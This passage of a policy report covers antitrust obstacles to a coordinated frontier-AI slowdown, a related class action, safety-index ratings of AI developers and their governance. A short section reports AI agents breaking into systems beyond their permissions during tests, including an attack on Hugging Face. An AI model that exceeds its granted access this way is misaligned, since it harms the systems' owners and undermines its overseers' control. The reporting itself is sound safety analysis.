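Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second could break competition law, and Amodei asked the American government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The law firm Holland & Knight gives examples of what companies might agree on. They might require a model that can hack well enough without help to pass certain safety tests before its developer goes any further. They might also limit the compute they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

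OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei the same day, but it is less clear how much they agreed to. Altman said that the industry needed to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's approach would do little about AI that speeds up AI research, since a developer can use a model for that without releasing it.

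Governments were less welcoming. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global.

### When courts condemn an agreement outright

American courts condemn some agreements outright as illegal *per se* and judge others by weighing their benefits and harms, an approach called the *rule of reason*. The approach a court applies often decides the case.

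Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that an agreed pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, which is normally illegal per se. He quotes a 1984 Supreme Court case about limits on televised college football, in which the Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements outright. In that case, though, the Court considered the colleges' reasons before ruling against them, because sports teams have to agree on some things to have a competition at all. AI developers would find this argument harder to use, because they already sell frontier models without agreeing on anything.

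Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the harms could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

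The design of a pause also matters. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. Felstead compares three versions:

- If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
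- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could well find it illegal per se.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

A pause is more likely to hold if companies have to notify each other, prove that they have stopped, and pay a penalty for cheating. But the same terms would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

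Combining Felstead's analysis with those of Holland & Knight and the legal publisher Mondaq suggests a rough ranking of the legal risk in the United States:

| What the companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company slows down or admits evaluators by itself | Very low | There is no agreement |
| They share news of attacks, flaws and accidents | Low | The information is technical and says little about business plans |
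| They test each other's models | Low for released models, less certain for unreleased ones | Early access can reveal a rival's plans |
| They set common safety standards | Moderate | Standards can shut out a competitor |
| They agree not to pass a capability checkpoint until a model is safe | High | The agreement can delay products |
| They agree to limit compute or the pace of progress | Very high | It looks like an agreement to restrict output |
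| They all pause because a statute requires it | Very low | They are obeying the law |

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had not fixed prices, so the case shows that an agreement to limit technical development can be punished on its own. The AI developers would have a better excuse than the carmakers, because they would be holding back a danger rather than an improvement.

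### Slowing down without an agreement

Companies might not need an agreement to slow down if they can see what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back without a contract because each watches the other and responds. American law generally allows a company to take account of its rivals' behaviour as long as it makes its own decisions.

Embedded evaluators could therefore achieve part of what Amodei wants from the second step. If they published reports showing which companies were holding back, each company could go slowly for as long as the others did. This restraint would be fragile, because any company could speed up without breaking a promise. The evaluators would also need to publish their findings, because if they passed one company's detailed plans privately to another, a court might treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

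Public promises carry some risk too. Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If a rival answered with the same promise, a plaintiff could describe the two statements as an offer and an acceptance.

### The class action

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made roughly that argument on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (xAI) and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

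*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort. The statement is weak evidence of an illegal deal, because American law generally lets rivals lobby the government together.

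The public statements of 12 September are better evidence, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed on something and that the agreement harmed customers. Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators, and Musk expected research to continue at the same speed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November, which does not look like a slowdown. The plaintiffs could reply that the models would have been better without the agreement, but that would be difficult to prove.

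The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and to move the dispute out of court and into arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

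Company lawyers take such cases seriously because a successful plaintiff normally receives three times the loss. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a joint slowdown made Anthropic's products worth 5 percent less to its customers for six months. At its October revenue rate of $81 billion a year, the customers would lose about $2 billion and Anthropic could owe about $6 billion. It might also have to pay for losses to its rivals' customers, because each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for all the harm. Anthropic could probably survive this, but its lawyers would have good reason to advise against signing.

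In another lawsuit, by contrast, four non-profit organisations asked a California state court on 12 November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health. If the non-profits won, the developers could all stop without making an agreement with each other.

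### What officials have said

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was the first American official to respond to Amodei's request. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He also said the combination sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from new competitors. He described this as his personal opinion.

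Stanley Woodward, who is running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more encouraging. He suggested that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and he invited any frontier laboratory with a concern to discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, his predecessor under President Biden, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, who led the FTC at the same time, also opposed an exemption and said existing laws already covered dangerous products.

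These officials and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Woodward and Kanter were talking about cooperation on safety, much of which is probably legal already. Neither said that companies could agree to limit their pace, which is what Amodei most needs permission for. AI companies may also have sought more than the narrow waiver he wrote about publicly. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

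Woodward also said in September that his department was considering guidance on AI safety, but it does not appear to have published any since. He may not be the one to decide, because in July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### Protection short of a full exemption

The existing protection for sharing cybersecurity information is the easiest to extend. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing information about cyber threats if they did it properly. The agencies meant technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it, and excluded prices, costs and business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by exempting such exchanges from antitrust law. Congress gave the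 act an expiry date and has extended it for only short periods, so companies would have to check that it was still in force.

AI developers could use the same approach for flaws in models, attempts to misuse them and accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Several already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, though Felstead notes that few details are public. He would create an exemption for the risks of frontier models, either in the 2015 act or in a new law. Neither the 2014 statement nor the act would clearly cover an agreement on the pace of development.

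The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects. It can also limit damages to the actual loss, so the $6 billion in the example above would fall to $2 billion. The Act could cover companies testing each other's models, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability. Each restriction would need a time limit and a public review process.

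The agencies could act without Congress by issuing guidelines. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and by July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than his remark about moats suggests.

Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. A letter would suit a joint testing programme. But neither guidelines nor a letter would bind state attorneys-general or private plaintiffs, though a judge might find them persuasive. The subscribers could still have sued even if the department had approved everything the companies did on 12 September.

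*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted in November wanted guidance but no exemption. One warned that even guidance should not ask the antitrust agencies to trade off competition against safety, because they have no expertise in safety and the engineers' case may forbid it. That is a serious problem for an agreed pause, which is meant to give up some competition for safety.

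A statute would deal with the problem more directly, because developers would not need permission to negotiate limits that Congress had set. Felstead points out that companies that stop because a law orders them to are not conspiring, though he doubts that Congress will pass such a law soon. Amodei moved toward this approach in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the overall pace of the frontier.

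### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Felstead sees a legal risk in the promise to assist a rival. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but it can't assist another company without some form of consent, and a court might view the result as an agreement to restrict output. The plan would also increase concentration. If OpenAI had lent Anthropic all the compute it was using at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. By the rough formula used earlier, that would have given it a lead of just under three months over Google DeepMind.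 Anthropic could have used that time to be more careful, but one fewer developer would have been there to check its work.

The promise was still in the charter when Felstead examined it in March 2026. It has little practical force because OpenAI alone decides who qualifies, and the charter gives no test for whether a project shares its values or is close to success. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the conditions. With three companies almost level, it can nearly always argue that no rival is ahead.

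### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

Critics doubt that companies competing for customers and investors should decide how fast AI advances. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei gave the critics some support by writing that coordination would allow more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

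Their suspicion has a precedent. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of the association's code. The steel-pipe makers said plastic was dangerous, but it was also a cheaper competitor. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the largest of them was not immune from an antitrust claim.

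A slowdown could also raise profits without improving safety. If the leading companies all agreed to train less, each could save billions on compute while its customers had no better product to switch to. The public would benefit only if the companies used the time to make their models safer, so an exemption should require outsiders to check that they do.

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a follower is 5 points behind on Epoch's index and everyone gains 15 points a year. The follower needs four months to reach the leader's present level. If every company agrees to halve its speed, the follower needs eight months, so the leader keeps its advantage for twice as long. If the companies agree not to go beyond the leader's present level until it is safe, the follower catches up in four months. Amodei's plan could include either kind of limit, and Anthropic's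 willingness to accept the second kind while it was ahead would be a good test of its motives.

An exemption by itself would not stop Meta, a start-up or a Chinese developer from staying out of the agreement and continuing at full speed, which would help them catch up. Ferguson's objection is therefore strongest where an exemption comes with rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and much weaker where the rules apply only at the frontier. It is also weaker against an exemption for sharing information about accidents, since that would help a small developer at least as much as a large one.

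A limit on pace that binds every company at the frontier should probably come from a legislature, which can hear from companies outside the leading group and change the rule later. The leaders would still lobby over where to set the limit, but they would have to do so in public, where a newcomer could argue against them.

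## How far the companies differ in safety practice and control

Until a legislature limits the pace of AI development, the companies mostly decide for themselves how careful to be. If they were all equally careful, it would hardly matter for safety which one led. The evidence suggests a wide gap in safety practice between the three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and xAI, with Meta in between. The differences among the leading three appear much smaller.

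### What the safety frameworks promise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each publish a *safety framework*, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework sets a threshold for each danger, such as help with biological weapons. The company tests each new model against these thresholds, which at OpenAI include the High and Critical levels, and promises safeguards if a model crosses one.

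A framework restrains a company only if the threshold is precise enough that managers can't argue their way around it, and if somebody has the authority to stop a release. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found problems with one or both at every company. (The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.)

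| Company | What the index credits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fairly detailed framework that commits it to outside audits | It describes its thresholds in words, without numbers |
| OpenAI | Broad tests and strong outside testing | Its leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | New rules on manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company | It is unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes |
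| Meta | More detail on how it identifies risks | It has no way to audit whether it follows the framework |
| xAI | Nothing listed | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a decision about release |

The frameworks have also become more alike on pausing. Anthropic has retreated from a promise to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such commitments. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. If every company will stop only when the others stop, changing which company leads won't make a pause much more likely.

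The companies differ more clearly in outside testing. OpenAI did best on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September by promising to let evaluators work inside the company. But a tester that depends on a developer for money or contracts may be reluctant to criticise it, so the institute now asks companies about their financial ties to their testers.

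### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, and send it to a panel of seven experts. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote two of the race models described earlier. Each expert grades the domains they know best. The institute averages the grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. Grades range from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

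The scores for late 2025 come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The domain grades are from summer 2026.

| Company | Late 2025 | Summer 2026 | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C- |
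| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |

Some changes in letter grade look larger than the changes in score behind them. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, just past the boundary. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is more substantial, since it lost almost half its score. The top three kept their order, and all three did badly on *existential safety*, the domain that matters most for transformative AI. It covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The panel thought no company was close to adequate in this domain, and the best grade was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI shared.

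### What the ratings miss

A company that publishes little tends to score badly, whatever it does in private. xAI answered earlier surveys from the institute but not this one, and answering is one of the 37 indicators. Part of its fall could therefore reflect less disclosure rather than less safety work. Reduced disclosure is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the panel also saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

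The institute can't verify what companies tell it. It also can't judge how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It lets the experts decide how much weight to give each indicator and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. The choice of experts could easily account for the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but almost certainly not the 1.36-point gap between Google DeepMind and xAI.

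Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own views about AI. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute organised that statement. Someone who opposes such a ban would reasonably give that indicator no weight. Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the method doesn't suit companies that release open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

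Rival ratings provide less of an independent check than one might hope. SaferAI, another non-profit, rated the companies' frameworks in July 2025, giving Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Like the institute, it ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but it put Meta slightly ahead of Google. The institute's index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the two could share mistakes. A third project, AI Lab Watch, was last updated in September 2025, so it is too old to be much use for judging the companies now.

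OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment in the index, whose evidence ends on 3 June 2026. The next month, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. This suggests that counting tests is a poor way to find out whether a developer can run them safely. It doesn't prove the grade was wrong, since a company that runs more tests has more that can go wrong.

### Models that exceeded their permissions

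OpenAI has the longest public record of such incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic comes next, with the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Google, Meta and xAI seem to have published nothing comparable.

Taken at face value, this record would make the two highest-rated companies the most dangerous. The trouble is that outsiders see only the incidents that a company notices and reports, or that a victim makes public. Suppose that one developer has 4 incidents in a year and reports 3 of them, while another has 10 and reports 1. The second developer looks three times safer and is in fact two and a half times worse. (These numbers are invented.)

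A company's incident count also depends on how many agents it runs and what tasks it gives them. A developer that gives thousands of agents difficult hacking tasks will have more break-ins than one that hardly tests for hacking, even if its models are better behaved. A fair comparison would divide incidents by the hours agents spent on similar tasks, but no company publishes that figure.

The index has the same problem in a milder form. Reporting incidents raises a company's score in one domain, but the same incidents can lower its score in another. Laws that require every developer to report serious incidents should eventually make the records easier to compare, and evaluators inside each company would also help. For now, a clean record at Google, Meta or xAI is very weak evidence of safety.

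### Who can overrule management

A safety framework is a company's promise to itself, so it matters who could make the managers keep it, or make them break it.

**Alphabet's** founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each, which gave them a little over half of all votes in 2025. Other shareholders can't outvote them, and they can replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet can also raise money for chips without weakening their control by selling shares that carry no votes.

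**Meta** has a similar arrangement, but its controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg, is also its chief executive. He has about 61 percent of the votes, so nobody can overrule him unless he breaks the law. This may affect the risk of a seizure of power more than the risk of accidents, because a plot needs fewer accomplices when one person already has the final say.

Elon Musk has even more control over **xAI**, through its parent company, SpaceX. He held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before it went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each share of his class carries ten votes, and the class elects a majority of the board. New Space Economy's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) reports that no one but Musk can dismiss him. It adds that shareholders must take disputes to arbitration, and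 must hold $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the company to submit a proposal.

**Anthropic** set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial interest in the company some power over it. Under the plan it published in 2023, the trustees would choose a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. Those directors could dismiss a chief executive who ignored safety. But the plan also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders' special share gives them a narrow majority on ordinary matters, which protects them from impatient investors but doesn't limit their own power.

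At **OpenAI**, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the company after the reorganisation of October 2025. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys-general of California and Delaware can take the foundation to court if it neglects its charitable purpose, an outside check that the other four companies lack. However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling decisions they had helped make.

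The only real test of such an arrangement came at OpenAI in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the staff without him. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem, because the staff of a frontier developer can easily find work at a rival.

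### What a stock-market listing changes

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, so all five companies except OpenAI are now public or belong to a public company.

Listing on a stock exchange forces a company to publish more. Anthropic's prospectus revealed its research spending and how much compute it has ordered, which outsiders could previously only estimate. But the law requires information that matters to investors, which can leave out a lot that matters for safety. Even the information for investors may be incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports a shareholder group's complaint that SpaceX's filing didn't mention how many of xAI's co-founders had left.

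Public investors can rarely vote out the managers of these companies, but they can sell their shares. If a long pause made investors sell Anthropic's shares, the price would fall, and Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount for compute. Alphabet would suffer less because it earns most of its money from other businesses. A listing therefore puts the most pressure on companies that still need to raise money.

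Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, whose directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives a board a good legal defence if it delays a model for safety. But it doesn't force the board to delay, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the purpose, and they would rarely sue for something that reduces their own returns.

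Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, made a similar point when he left in August 2026 to start his own public benefit corporation. He said the new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He was talking about scientific research, but the same freedom could apply to safety. The company won't be entirely free of Google either, because Google is an investor and will supply its cloud services.

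### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

DeepMind's founders tried and failed to get safeguards of this kind from inside a large company. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale to Google, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. Google also agreed to an ethics board but never publicly named its members.

The founders later decided this wasn't enough and spent years negotiating for more. They suggested a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those non-profits use. According to the Wall Street Journal, they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

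DeepMind's bargaining position was strongest before its sale to Google, when Facebook also wanted to buy it. By 2021 Google owned all of it and had already paid for years of heavy losses. The founders could threaten to resign, but they couldn't take the company, its models or its computers with them, so Google could refuse without losing much.

DeepMind lost more of its independence when Google merged it with Google Brain, and again in August 2026, when Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind day to day from Google's headquarters in California. He reports directly to Pichai but does not have the title of chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) quotes DeepMind engineers who saw the change as another step towards absorption into Google. Google disputed that and said DeepMind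 would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

A dispute over military work shows how little power DeepMind's staff had. In February 2025 Google dropped a public commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal in June. Staff in London campaigned for a union, which Google declined to recognise voluntarily.

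People disagree about whether military contracts make AI more dangerous, so Google's deal doesn't prove that the company is careless. OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts, and neither had a parent company that overruled its laboratory. DeepMind's history suggests that a promise of independence is worth little unless someone outside the parent company can enforce it. The ethics board was full of Google executives and lacked that power, which a trustee with a veto written into the sale contract might have had.

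### Does a rich parent reduce the pressure to race?

One argument for expecting Alphabet to be more cautious than its rivals is that its other income would support it if Gemini fell behind. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Google could do very well in AI without being at the frontier, because it also has chips, a cloud and applications. In the Armstrong model, losing should hurt Alphabet less, so it should take fewer risks to win.

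Alphabet hasn't behaved that way recently. According to Nolan, one DeepMind engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race". When Google announced the change of leadership, Pichai told staff they had to accelerate, and Kavukcuoglu promised "absolute intention and velocity". Nolan spoke to only four current and former employees, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, but the executives' own memos give the same impression.

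Google missed three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro in the summer. The engineers blamed a failure to give programming enough priority, and Google said the model was still in testing. Neither explanation suggests that Google held the model back because it was dangerous.

Page and Brin can outvote all of Alphabet's other shareholders. Those shareholders still have some influence, because they can sell their shares, and many of Alphabet's staff are partly paid in shares. But Alphabet could accept a year of lower profits for the sake of safety if Page and Brin wanted it to. Brin seems to want the opposite. He came out of retirement to work on Gemini, and in a 2025 memo to the team, which the New York Times reported, he recommended working 60 hours a week and wrote that Google could win the race to AGI.

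Comparing all five companies doesn't support the claim about rich parent companies either. Google, Meta and xAI can all draw on a large business outside AI, and they have the three lowest scores in the table of ratings. xAI is the most extreme case, since other income kept it in the race without making it noticeably careful. SpaceX's AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while its satellite internet service, Starlink, brought in nearly 70 percent of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

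Five companies are too few to prove that having a rich parent company makes a developer's safety practice worse. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they started the company, which probably explains its safety score better than its lack of a parent does. Money from another business allows a developer to slow down, but whether it does depends on the people with voting control. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, those people have so far chosen to compete hard.

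### The choice of leader against the intensity of the race

Suppose that a policy makes a careful company more likely to lead but also makes the race closer. The following numbers are invented. Company A would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10 percent if it led, and company B with a probability of 8 percent. The policy moves 10 percentage points of the chance of leading from A to B. The total risk falls by

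0.10 × (10 − 8) = 0.2 percentage points.

If the closer race also makes every company cut corners on safety, and this adds 1 percentage point to the risk whoever leads, the total risk rises by 0.8 points even though the safer company is more likely to lead. To offset the added risk, the policy would have to raise the safer company's chance of leading by 50 percentage points, or the two companies' risks would have to differ by 10 points instead of 2.

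If xAI really has no meaningful safety team, the difference in risk between it and Anthropic could be 10 percentage points, and keeping xAI out of first place could be worth a somewhat closer race. A gap that large is much less plausible among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The index doesn't show how large the gaps are, because nobody knows how many percentage points of risk separate a C+ from a C.

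The calculation also assumes that only the leader can cause a catastrophe. If a careless follower can cause one too, moving B ahead of A reduces the danger less, because A could still cause a catastrophe. The intensity of the race would then matter even more, since it affects the followers as well as the leader.
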